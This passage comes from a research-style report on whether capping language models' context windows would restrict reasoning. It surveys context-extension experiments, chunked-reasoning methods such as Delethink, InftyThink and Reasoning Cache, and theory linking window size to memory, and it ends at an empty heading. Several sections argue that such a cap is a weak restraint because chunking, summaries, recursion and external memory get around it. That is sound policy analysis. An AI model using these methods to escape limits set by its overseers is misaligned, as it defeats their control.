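The largest gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a math model with only a 4K-token window. Yang and colleagues multiplied its theta by 16 and then merged it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a general model with a one-million-token window. They merged the models by taking a weighted average of their parameters, with 30% from the long-context model. They averaged the scores over the short and long training sets.

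| Preparation before fine-tuning | MATH500 | AIME | Average length of AIME answers |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 85.04 | 15.00 | 6,940 |
| Theta multiplied by 16 | 88.20 | 26.67 | 16,179 |
| Theta multiplied by 16, then merging | 88.70 | 28.00 | 21,592 |

Nearly doubling an AIME score is a large effect, but this comparison is less fair than the Llama one. Even many of the "short" answers were too long for the unextended model's 4K window. That model scored lower on AIME after training on long answers (13.78%) than on short ones (16.22%), while both extended versions did better with long answers. Merging also brings in whatever else the second model had learned, but it contributed little, since changing theta alone produced 11.7 of the 13 points.

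The extended model's AIME answers were about three times as long as before, so the gain probably reflects more reasoning per question as well as better use of the training data. A 4K limit clearly hurts the performance of a mathematics model, but this experiment gives no reason to think that such a model needs a million tokens.

### What very long windows added

Yang and colleagues recommend extending a model's context window, for example to 128K tokens, before reasoning fine-tuning. To test whether extending it further helps, they merged the million-token Qwen model with its ordinary 32K version in different proportions and fine-tuned the merged models.

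The 32K version alone averaged 84.16% on MATH500. A merge with 10% of the million-token model averaged 84.92%, and one with 70% averaged 84.38%. The million-token model alone scored 82.88%. On AIME, the best merge scored one point higher than the 32K version, and the million-token model scored 2.5 points lower. Scores on GSM8K barely changed.

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker effective use of context. On harder tasks at 32K, including questions about a text, the million-token model scored slightly lower than the 32K model. But the four models' scores on those tasks were all between 77.7 and 79.5, too close to support much of a correlation. It seems safer to conclude that a context window longer than the answers required added little or nothing.

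### Later tests by other groups

The closest later test is IBM's *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using a mixture rich in worked mathematics, code and science. They applied the same recipe at three points in the development of Granite-4 Micro, a three-billion-parameter model. When mid-training came before long-context extension, the model scored 9.38% or 10.00% on the 2024 AIME, depending on the point chosen, and at most 65.88% on MATH500. When it came after extension, the model scored 23.59% and 77.44%, respectively.

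The mid-training used 8K sequences in every case, so the extended model had no advantage in reading the examples. This result therefore supports a general benefit better than the long-answer results for Llama do. However, the extended model had also received more pretraining by the time its context was extended. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have been a stronger starting point, and they consider the finding preliminary.

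They also varied the length of the mid-training sequences. Going from 8K to 16K raised the 2024 AIME score from 27.19% to 31.82% and the score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, from 34.34% to 38.89%. Going to 32K improved the score on one programming test but left the others about the same or slightly lower, so a moderate increase gave most of the benefit, as it did with Llama 3 8B.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. Granite-3.3, an eight-billion-parameter model, was mid-trained on mathematics and code at a context length of 8K. Its 128K score on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks, fell from 59.09 to 6.46, while its average on three mathematics tests rose from 8.95% to 44.99%. The model still scored 89.02 on RULER at 8K, which was evidently enough for a large improvement in reasoning. Good retrieval at 128K therefore can't be a general requirement for learning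 mathematics.

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) followed Qwen2.5-7B while its developers extended its context window from 4K to 32K tokens. Retrieval improved quickly, peaking after about 4,000 training steps, but accuracy on tasks that required reasoning over long inputs stayed at around 10%, even with prompts that asked for a chain of thought. The result shows that a longer context window doesn't produce reasoning by itself. It doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because these checkpoints had not undergone reasoning fine-tuning.

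*When Long Helps Short* (2025) comes closer to Yang and colleagues' claim. Models fine-tuned only on long examples matched or beat models fine-tuned on short ones on short-input tests, with a notable advantage in mathematics. That study varied the length of the examples, whereas Yang and colleagues varied the model's ability to use them. A developer under a tight cap would also be unable to train on the long examples.

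Yang and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work, but *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) had already tested it with windows of 4K, 8K and 16K, using the same starting model and number of training samples. The 8K window gave better results than 4K, as expected, but also better than 16K. The researchers think a model needs more training to use a longer window. If so, the best window depends on the developer's budget, and a cap on window length would restrict well-funded developers the most.

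### When developers extend, and the reasons they give

Several technical reports describe extension before or during reasoning training. They usually explain it as a matter of space:

- Microsoft doubled theta for Phi-4-reasoning and trained it on sequences of up to 32K instead of 16K. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the purpose was to make room for reasoning tokens. This happened during the reasoning fine-tuning itself, with no separate stage beforehand.
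- The Allen Institute for AI extended its open Olmo 3 models to 65K before teaching them to reason. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, call long input and output "a crucial feature to unlock reasoning and tool-use capabilities".
- The developers of Ling 2.0 spent 150 billion tokens of mid-training on long-context extension and the next 600 billion on data that included chains of thought, as *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes. They credit the reasoning data, not the order of the two steps, with raising the model's potential.

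These are choices by experienced developers, but they aren't controlled comparisons. Developers also differ on when to extend the context window. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's was extended before mid-training, Qwen 3's after it, and GLM 4.5's only after supervised fine-tuning. GLM 4.5's order is hard to reconcile with a strict need to extend first.

Lengthening the context window also lowered Olmo 3's mathematics scores. The 32-billion-parameter base model's average fell from 69.7 to 61.4, and the smaller model's fell from 59.8 to 54.4. *LongReD* (2025) reports similar losses on short texts in extended versions of Llama 3 8B, with smaller losses in versions whose internal activations stayed closer to the original's. Subsequent reasoning training may reverse these losses, as it did for Llama in the theta experiment. Olmo 3.1 Think, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model,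 reached 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, but that figure doesn't show how well it would have done without extension.

### Coding and terminal agents

The argument about space is stronger for agents, whose records are often longer than mathematical answers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA mid-trains models at 256K before fine-tuning them as coding agents. They argue that whole code repositories, commit histories and agents' records don't fit in the 8K sequences of ordinary pretraining. Their more than one million agent records total 39 billion tokens, an average of just under 40,000 per record.

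Mid-training on 500 billion tokens raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 60.7% to 64.5%. The baseline had no mid-training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer sequences from that of the new data. In a smaller run, most of the improvement came from adding agent records, and mid-training on the other data alone gained less than a point.

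In the same project, Singhal and colleagues made a more direct comparison, which they mention only in passing. They gave identical fine-tuning to two versions of a Nemotron model, neither of which had the new mid-training. One came straight from pretraining with an 8K-token context, and the other had already been extended to one million tokens. The 8K version scored 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified, and the extended version scored 60.7%. On a multilingual version of the test, they scored 55.9% and 55.8%, respectively. Singhal and colleagues attribute such differences to run-to-run variation.

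The fine-tuning covered 100 billion tokens and presumably included many sequences longer than 8K, so the first model could learn to use a longer window while learning to act as an agent. Lengthening the sequences in fine-tuning doesn't always help either. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to work through a command line. Raising the sequence length from about 32K to 65K didn't significantly improve results, and testing with the standard window of about 40K gave better results. Most of the good examples already fitted, and the longest ones tended to be noisy.

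The Nemotron comparison suggests that a developer who skipped the long-context stage could still train a comparable coding agent by fine-tuning on long sequences. A cap on sequence length in training would therefore have to cover fine-tuning too, which would also rule out the longer worked answers that improved mathematical reasoning.

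## Long reasoning inside an 8,000-token window: Delethink

The theta experiment lengthened a model's window so that its answers would fit. A developer under a cap could instead keep the window short and continue the reasoning across successive windows. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to do this. The model could see only the question and up to about 8,000 tokens of its own reasoning at a time, yet it scored higher on competition mathematics than a copy trained with a window three times as long.

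The method is called Delethink because it deletes earlier thinking as it goes. In a Markovian process, the next step depends only on the present state, not on how the process got there.

### How the method works

Delethink has three settings: the chunk size C, the carry-over m and the maximum number of chunks I.

1. The model reads the question and writes up to C tokens of reasoning.
2. If it hasn't finished, the harness clears the window and opens a new one containing the question and the last m tokens of reasoning.
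3. The model writes up to C − m new tokens. The harness repeats step 2 until the model finishes or has used all I chunks.

The harness also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan. The window therefore has to hold the question plus roughly C tokens. The first chunk adds C tokens of reasoning and each later one adds C − m, so the total budget is

C + (I − 1)(C − m)

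The main experiment used C = 8,192, m = 4,096 and I = 5, and a later one raised I to 23:

5 chunks: 8,192 + 4 × 4,096 = 24,576 tokens

23 chunks: 8,192 + 22 × 4,096 = 98,304 tokens

Suppose the model is counting the solutions to an equation in three cases and finds 14 in the first case at token 3,000. When the harness clears the window at token 8,192, it keeps only the tokens from 4,097 onward. Unless the model has repeated the 14 in those tokens, it has to work through the first case again.

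Only text passes from one chunk to the next, because the harness discards the key-value cache and recomputes it for the carried tokens. Sliding-window attention, which most layers of Gemma 4 use, retains more information, because the stored keys and values of recent tokens can still reflect older tokens that have left the window. Positions restart in each chunk, so the rotation angles stay within the range of a short window and the model needs none of the extension methods used on Llama.

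Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever carry-over leads to a correct answer, so nobody has to specify what a good carry-over looks like. At each training step, the model makes eight attempts at each of 128 questions. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the budget and 0 otherwise. Every token in every chunk of that attempt gets the same weight in training, (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight attempts succeed, their tokens get a weight of about +1.7 and the tokens of the other six get about −0.6. If an attempt succeeds because the model repeated the 14 just before the cut, training makes such repetition more likely.

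### Comparison with ordinary training

Aghajohari and colleagues started from R1-Distill 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained one copy with Delethink and another with ordinary reinforcement learning in a single 24K-token window. Both copies had a reasoning budget of 24K tokens and trained for 1,000 steps on the same set of about 40,000 competition problems. They tuned the training settings for the ordinary method and reused them for Delethink, so the comparison doesn't favour their method.

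The two copies started with equal performance. After training, the Delethink copy scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. It matched or slightly beat the ordinary copy on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Neither copy improved much on those two tests, whose subjects were absent from the training data. Each AIME has only 30 questions, and the researchers used the 2024 one to choose which version of each model to test, so a small lead there means little. The short window did no visible harm, which matters more for a cap.

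A third copy, trained in the ordinary way with a budget of 8K, fell 5.5% short of Delethink. Their windows were about the same size, so the difference came from the additional 16K tokens of reasoning that Delethink spread over later windows. With the total budget held at about 24K, training with 4K chunks gave nearly the same results as training with 8K chunks. With 2K chunks, the model started much lower and stayed behind, though it still improved on the original.

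### Reasoning past the trained budget

Given more than 24K tokens in the test, the ordinary copies stopped improving at about their trained limits. The Delethink copy kept improving up to 128K, and it solved some AIME 2025 problems only after reasoning for as many as 140K tokens.

Much of this advantage seems to come from working in chunks rather than from Delethink training. When Aghajohari and colleagues ran the ordinary 24K copy in 8K chunks, its AIME 2025 score rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as all its reinforcement learning had added. The gain was smaller with 16K chunks. They suspect that a model trained to finish within 24K tokens behaves as if it had plenty of room left when it never sees more than 8K, which would make it reason for longer.

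They then raised the limit to 23 chunks and trained the Delethink copy for another 150 steps on harder problems. It scored 49% on AIME 2024, and its answers averaged 36K tokens there and 42K on AIME 2025. It matched or beat the earlier Delethink model running with a 128K budget. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they couldn't afford an ordinary 96K run for comparison.

Instead, they estimated how long it would take from the time of a single training step. With reasoning that averages 96K tokens, ordinary training would take 27 months on one H100 (a data-centre GPU), and Delethink would take 7. Delethink is faster because attention makes fewer comparisons between queries and keys. Going from 8K to 96K tokens in one window multiplies the number of comparisons by 12², or 144. With 8K chunks that each carry half their length into the next, the number rises only about 23-fold,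 since there are 23 chunks and each needs as many comparisons as the original 8K.

For answers shorter than about 30K tokens, Delethink needs slightly more computation, because the model processes the carried tokens twice. Even so, a training step with a 24K budget took 215 seconds instead of 248.5, because a smaller cache speeds up generation. Developers who want very long reasoning therefore have a financial reason to split it into chunks, even if nobody caps their windows.

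### Models without Delethink training

Existing reasoning models can work in chunks without extra training or a special prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three R1-Distill models. In each cell, the first score is for ordinary reasoning in a 32K window and the second is for reasoning in chunks. The two methods didn't necessarily use the same number of tokens.

| Model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
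| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1.5B | 29.3 / 37.2 | 23.6 / 29.5 | 33.9 / 34.6 | 19.2 / 19.9 |
| 7B | 54.4 / 64.1 | 40.5 / 47.1 | 50.7 / 50.2 | 37.9 / 39.7 |
| 14B | 68.9 / 71.8 | 52.8 / 52.5 | 55.6 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 52.2 |

More tokens alone wouldn't explain the gains. Aghajohari and colleagues also made the models continue in a single window by cutting off each finished answer and adding the word "Wait". On AIME 2024, this lowered the 1.5B model's score to 24.6% and the 7B model's to 50.1%. In one example, the model reached the right answer three times and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

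Larger models needed larger chunks. The researchers tested GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba. With 16K chunks, Qwen3 matched or exceeded its ordinary scores and GPT-OSS came close, but with 8K chunks both scored below their ordinary results. The chunked models also solved nearly the same questions as they did in one window. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS got 161 right in chunks and 159 in one window, while Qwen3 got 138 either way. The researchers didn't have the compute to train models of this size, so they couldn't test whether training would make 8K chunks sufficient.

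They offer three speculative explanations. Models learn from human reasoning, and people tend to write out a result again when they need it. Developers also do most pretraining on short sequences, so models may reason better in a short context. And 8K tokens is a lot of working space, nearly 20 pages of a textbook.

All of these models had learned to reason in long windows before the experiments limited them to short ones. The R1-Distill models have a native window of 32K, and the Qwen3 model has 256K. The experiments therefore show that a model can still reason when its window is capped, but they are much weaker evidence about a model trained entirely under a cap.

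### When the carry-over is too small

Aghajohari and colleagues varied the carry-over from 1K to 7K tokens while keeping the chunks at 8K and the total budget about constant. The R1-Distill models, again without Delethink training, did about equally well at every size, so 1K tokens, or roughly a page and a half of text, was enough for them to continue. Qwen3, however, scored clearly higher with larger carry-overs on both AIMEs and on LiveCodeBench. The size of the carry-over mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3's answers were shorter.

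Smaller chunks also made the R1-Distill models more sensitive to carry-over size. With 4K chunks, the 7B model benefited from a larger carry-over on most tests. With 2K chunks, models wrote much longer answers than with 4K or 8K chunks and almost never finished within the budget.

The researchers also looked for a task on which the method would fail, and chose crosswords. A solver has to remember the grid and every word found so far, and may need a word from the beginning to check one near the end. On 7×7 puzzles, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 did about as well in chunks as in one window. On 14×14 puzzles they did worse, though they still solved some. Neither model had trained with Delethink, so this doesn't show how much training would help. Even with training, though, a record larger than m can't fit into the carry-over.

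A long chain of reasoning can therefore be easy to break up, because the difficulty depends on how much of it the model still needs at each boundary. Theoretical work on short windows also suggests this. For example, a model may spend 40,000 tokens exploring a competition problem and need only a few equations from that work to continue.

### Summaries instead of the last few thousand tokens

Delethink carries over the end of each chunk, whatever it contains. An earlier method, *InftyThink*, has the model write a summary instead. To create the training data, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) divided long mathematical answers by DeepSeek-R1 at sentence breaks into segments of at most 4K tokens, and had Llama 3.3 70B summarise the progress after each segment. This turned 220,000 answers into 333,000 short training examples. Each one trains the model to read a question and a summary, reason for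 one segment, and then write either a new summary or the final answer.

This comes closer to testing a cap on training length. One of the models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the same family as the 4K-window model that gained much from a larger theta. It scored 32.92% on AIME 2024 and 43.94% on GPQA-Diamond after fine-tuning on the original long answers, and 43.96% and 52.97% after fine-tuning on the segmented versions. The first version was at a disadvantage because nearly half of the long answers exceeded 4K tokens. But when Yan and colleagues stretched the window by position interpolation, it helped less than segmenting on every test.

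A developer can thus teach a model long reasoning using only short sequences. However, the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote them in a long window, so a cap that applied to every developer would make such examples harder to produce. Segmenting also helped the larger models less. Averaged over three tests, it added 5.9 points for a 1.5B model, almost nothing for a 14B model and 1.2 points for a 32B model.

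Summaries worked less well without training. When Yan and colleagues only prompted R1-Distill 1.5B to summarise and continue, its AIME 2024 score rose slightly, from 24.79% to 26.85%, but its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 34.69% to 26.76%. Using a stronger summariser, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered only part of the loss.

Reinforcement learning improved the summaries considerably. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) taught R1-Distill 1.5B the summary format, then rewarded whole attempts for reaching the right answer, much as Delethink does. With segments of about 6K tokens and summaries of about 1K, the model scored 50.94% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.75% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 37.50%, compared with 29.81% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The advantage was smaller for a four-billion-parameter model, which scored 52.29% on AIME 2024 with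 InftyThink+ and 50.31% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The model also chooses when to stop and summarise, which helps modestly. Forcing a summary every 5K tokens lowered the trained model's AIME 2024 score from 50.94% to 48.44%.

In one test, Yan and colleagues replaced the model's own summaries with another model's. Before reinforcement learning, this raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 29.48% to 32.40%, but afterwards it lowered the score from 50.94% to 48.42%. The training had evidently made the model better at writing summaries that it could itself continue from.

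### Half a million tokens from a 16K training limit

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, went further beyond the training length. Their model usually makes a complete attempt at a problem in each round. It then summarizes the attempt in a paragraph or two, discards the original and tries again using the summary. Most often it checks the earlier result, and sometimes it tries a new approach. An attempt can run to 16K tokens and a summary to 2K, so the method needs a window of about 20K.

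Wu and colleagues stored summaries from previous training and restarted the model from them, so they could train the later rounds without generating very long attempts. They rewarded each new attempt separately for a correct answer. Attempts in training never exceeded 16K tokens, yet the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT rose from 40% with 16K tokens to nearly 70% with 512K.

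The table separates the effect of working in rounds from the effect of training for it. All the models are four-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models that worked in rounds had a total budget of 192K tokens on the first two tests and 256K on the others. IMO-AnswerBench covers olympiad mathematics, and FrontierScience physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | HMMT Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
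| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Original, one attempt | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Original, in rounds | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary training, one attempt | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Ordinary training, in rounds | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Trained for rounds, in rounds | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |
| Alibaba's reasoning version, one attempt of up to 81K | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |

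Working in rounds accounts for more than half of the improvement over the original model on HMMT. Training adds the rest and takes the model past Alibaba's specialised reasoning version on three of the four tests. The model also improved on science, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models on questions that the original model had failed in all of 256 separate attempts. Given 16 tries of up to 256K tokens each, the original model solved 20% of them by working in rounds, and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

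Shortening attempts from 16K to 8K tokens made almost no difference to the untrained model, but at 4K nearly half of the attempts were cut off before finishing, and accuracy fell substantially. At that length, the summaries recorded too little progress to build on, and the model tended to start again. Accuracy was highest with summaries of two paragraphs or more. It was lower with very brief summaries, and also when the model carried over the whole previous attempt.

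### What follows for a cap

A window of 8K to 20K tokens is enough for competition mathematics, and probably for similar problems in science and programming, if the model reasons in chunks. Small models do almost as well this way, or even better. One objection to a cap was that agents could get around it but long reasoning could not, because a half-finished argument is hard to resume. For these problems, that objection now looks mostly wrong. The evidence is weaker for larger models, since the reinforcement learning in these studies stops at four billion parameters and GPT-OSS did worse with 8K chunks. The evidence also covers only short questions with answers that a program can check. Aghajohari and colleagues write that the approach could never work for retrieval from long texts.

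The same results make a cap on the context window less useful as a restraint, because it doesn't limit how long a model can reason about a problem. With an 8K window, Delethink allowed 98,304 tokens of reasoning in training and more in use. Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can also set up chunked reasoning easily, since the published example of Delethink's loop is fewer than 50 lines of Python.

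Training for chunked reasoning could also improve agents. When an agent's window fills up, it must continue from its instructions and a short record of its progress, much as these models continue from a question and a carry-over. A cap restrains agents only if they do this badly, but a developer who wants to preserve reasoning under the cap has to train the model to do it well. Some evidence suggests that the skill transfers. The model that Wu and colleagues trained was also better than the original and the ordinarily trained version at using other harnesses that feed a model its earlier work.

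Those harnesses, however, were for solving problems, where a model that loses an intermediate result, such as the 14 solutions in the first case, can derive it again from the question. Agents also need information that they can't recover by reasoning. If an agent's window no longer shows that it has already sent a payment, the agent has to find a record of the payment somewhere outside the window.

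## What a window limits in theory: memory, not the number of steps

Delethink generated almost 100,000 tokens of reasoning with a window of about 8,000 tokens. Complexity theory, which studies the resources a computation needs, explains why this can work and where it must fail. It measures the number of steps and the amount of memory separately, and a short window mainly limits the memory.

### Time and space

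Theorists usually measure memory and the number of steps on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules use the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head to determine what it writes, where the head moves and which state comes next. Time is the number of steps before the machine stops, and space is the number of cells it uses. Both tend to grow with the length n of the input, so they are written as t(n) and s(n). The notation O(s(n)), "of order s(n)", means at most some constant multiple of s(n).

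A computation can take an enormous number of steps while using very little memory. One example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the formula true. A machine can try every combination, erasing each before it writes the next. With 50 variables, it needs memory only for the formula, one combination and some scratch work, but it may have to try 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

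### The theorem

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, compare Turing machines with transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models. They define WINDOW[s(n)] as the set of yes/no problems that a transformer can solve with a window of O(s(n)) tokens. The number of parameters and their precision stay the same however long the input is, and the model may write any amount of reasoning before it answers. SPACE[s(n)] is the set of yes/no problems that a Turing machine can solve with O(s(n)) cells. The theorem states that

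WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)], provided s(n) ≥ n

The condition means the window must be at least as long as the input. Most earlier proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines needed a window that also held every step of the computation.

One half of the proof shows that a Turing machine with O(s(n)) cells of memory can simulate the model. The machine keeps the latest s(n) tokens in a buffer and computes the next token using another O(s(n)) cells. It then adds that token to the buffer, deletes the oldest and clears its workspace. Because it reuses the same cells for each token, it doesn't need more memory when the model reasons for longer.

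The other half shows that the model can do everything the machine can. Li and Wang use a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. It reads and removes the symbol at the front and adds a new one at the back. A sliding context window behaves the same way, since the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. Li and Wang build a one-layer transformer whose single attention head looks up the oldest token. The rest of the layer combines that token's symbol with the state recorded in the newest token to produce the next symbol and state.

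For example, a model can run a counter in a window that holds four tokens: a marker # and a three-digit binary number, written with the ones digit first. When the model reads #, it writes # and sets the carry to 1. When it reads a digit, it adds the carry. The table shows the steps from 1 (written 100) to 2 (written 010).

| Token read at the front | Carry before | Token written at the back | Carry after | Window afterwards |
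| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| (start) | | | 0 | # 1 0 0 |
| # | 0 | # | 1 | 1 0 0 # |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 0 # 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 # 0 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | # 0 1 0 |

This counter writes 32 tokens before it repeats. With 100 digits and a window of 101 tokens, it would go through about 10³⁰ numbers before repeating.

The construction is slow, however. When the Turing machine moves its head one cell to the left, the model may have to copy out nearly the whole window to reach that cell, because a queue moves in only one direction. A computation of t(n) steps in s(n) cells therefore takes O(t(n)·s(n)) tokens of reasoning. With a memory of 8,192 cells, each step could take thousands of tokens.

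*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, December 2025) reduces the number of tokens per step by using many queues of increasing size. Symbols the machine will need soon stay in the short queues, which are quick to go through, and the model rarely has to move anything in the long ones. Each step takes O(s(n)^(6k/K)) tokens, where k is the machine's number of tapes and K is the model's number of layers times its number of heads. With two tapes and K = 24, the exponent is one half, so 8,192 tokens per step become about 90, ignoring constant factors. Li and Wang put K at 1,000 to 10,000 for modern models, which would make the exponent tiny. The window stays at s(n) + 1 tokens.

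Erasing finished work can also keep the window short. In *PENCIL* (2025), the model puts special markers around its intermediate thoughts and their result, and the harness deletes the thoughts and keeps the result. This method uses only O(t(n)) tokens in total, but the proof requires the model's numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the computation.

### What a fixed window can do

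In Li and Wang's theorem, the window and the distance at which the attention head looks back both grow with the input, but a deployed model has the same window size for every input. Cui, Wei and He (2026) therefore argue in *Position* that theorists should study a fixed model together with its harness, because how the harness manages the context can matter more than the model.

They first consider a harness that only summarises. It feeds the input into a window of N tokens until the window is full, has the model replace the contents with a summary, and continues. Because the harness never returns to text it has already summarised, a Turing machine can imitate the system with N cells and a fixed workspace. The system's memory therefore stays constant as the input grows.

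Constant memory restricts the system to regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one pass. The system could tell whether a text of any length contains an even number of commas, but not whether two texts of any length, one after the other, are identical. There are more possible first texts than possible summaries, so two different texts must lead to the same summary, and from then on the system treats them alike. Truncation and Delethink have the same limit because each keeps a bounded number of tokens.

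The table gives the classification by Cui and colleagues for a model with a fixed window and fixed precision.

| What the harness does | What it stores outside the window | Memory of the whole system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises when the window is full | Only input the model hasn't read yet | Constant |
| Feeds the model from the front of a stored text, removes one token and adds one at the end | A text as long as the input | Proportional to the input |
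| Does the same but adds up to two tokens | A text that can grow | Unlimited |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Whatever the model has written | Unlimited |

The second method works like the counter, except that the queue is outside the window. Cui and colleagues show that a window of two tokens is then enough to run any computation whose memory is proportional to the input. If the model can add two tokens for each one removed, the text can grow and memory is no longer limited by the input's length. That result and the external-memory result come from earlier work by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues. The external-memory result rests on experiments in which a real language model performed all the basic operations of a universal computer, and Cui and colleagues note that it lacks a proof of how a transformer would do so.

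The comparison excludes more powerful tools because they would make it trivial. For example, if the harness can run Python programs, the system can compute anything computable, regardless of the model.

A model can also get past the limit by calling fresh copies of itself. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that can pause, give a subtask to a copy with an empty window, and continue with only the answer. Each copy can make calls of its own. For a window of S(n) tokens that is at least as long as the input, they prove that no method that keeps all its work in a single sequence can do better than summarising, which can solve every problem in SPACE[S(n)]. Recursive calls of unlimited depth can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S(n)) steps, which theorists widely believe to be a larger set. This advantage disappears if the depth has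 a fixed limit.

The extra power comes from the paused contexts, which are stored outside the window and can total far more text than any window holds. Files and growing queues help for the same reason. In each case, the stored material can grow with the task, and the model needs only a small piece of it at a time. Some systems combine these methods. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026), for example, adds external memory to PENCIL's erasing rule.

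### How large a constant can be

"Constant memory" sounds more restrictive than it is. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A window of 8,192 tokens therefore holds

8,192 × 16.6 ≈ 136,000 bits ≈ 17 kilobytes

The window can be in 100,000^8,192 different states, which is a one followed by 40,960 zeros. Each token added to the window's length multiplies that number by 100,000. A deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself, but this number is too large for that to limit the length of its reasoning in practice.

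Seventeen kilobytes is enough for a detailed plan. Two hundred steps at 30 tokens each take 6,000 tokens, which leaves about 2,000 for working on the current step. It isn't enough for a large body of evidence, since 100 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each would fill the window about 120 times. A summary of those papers could fit, but the model could not check a detail that the summary omitted.

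Even less information can pass from one window to the next. Delethink usually carries over 4,096 tokens, which hold at most 8.5 kilobytes in addition to the question, and a summary of about 1,000 tokens holds about 2 kilobytes. Readable English uses only a small part of this capacity, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

A window of one million tokens is also constant memory. It holds about 2 megabytes, less than many phone photos. An ordinary disk holds hundreds of thousands of times as much.

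### What the theorems leave out

These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Li and Wang call this an open question in their second paper. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no general method can compute how long the training examples must be to guarantee correct behaviour at every length. This length can be computed for models with fixed precision, but it can be exponentially large.

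There is some evidence that theory can predict what models learn. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, analyse models closer to those in use and find that, with summaries, model size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the memory, not of the time. When they trained models on Sudoku, their predictions were closer to what the models could learn than those of earlier theories that assumed high precision.

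Yang, Srebro and Li tested learning more directly by training a small transformer on proofs that a solver had written for Go positions on a 4×4 board. On new positions similar to those in training, the model reproduced the entire proof in 73.4% of cases with an ordinary chain of thought, 71.0% with PENCIL and 91.8% with recursive calls. On positions that needed longer proofs than any in training, the figures were 1.0%, 5.6% and 38.5%, so the model usually failed even with recursive calls.

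The theorems also assume that the model never makes a mistake. If each step has a 99.99% chance of being correct and the model can't recover from an error, it completes 10,000 steps in 37% of attempts and 100,000 steps in fewer than one in 10,000. Real models sometimes recover from errors, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it shows why a model can almost always fail at a long computation that is possible in theory.

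Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that an agent with a memory and some simple tools can perform any computation a Turing machine can. Their agent's decision module reads the whole memory at each step, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a short window. In their experiment, language models solved arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. The agent chose one operation at a time, calculated it and wrote the result into memory, using tools that did no arithmetic themselves. GLM4.5-air solved 83.38% of the expressions this way, compared with 72.92% in a single response. At 30 operators the agent was ahead by 35 percentage points. On short expressions the agents sometimes did no better than a single response, or did worse, because one wrong step was enough to spoil the answer.

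The theorems also don't establish how much memory a real task needs. Li and Wang cite a 2025 result by Ryan Williams, who proved that a machine can redo any computation of t steps using memory of order √(t·log t). Long tasks therefore never strictly need memory in proportion to their length, but the version that saves memory can take far more steps than the original. Nobody has a formula for how much memory or how many steps a software project or a scientific investigation needs.

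### What a cap rules out in principle

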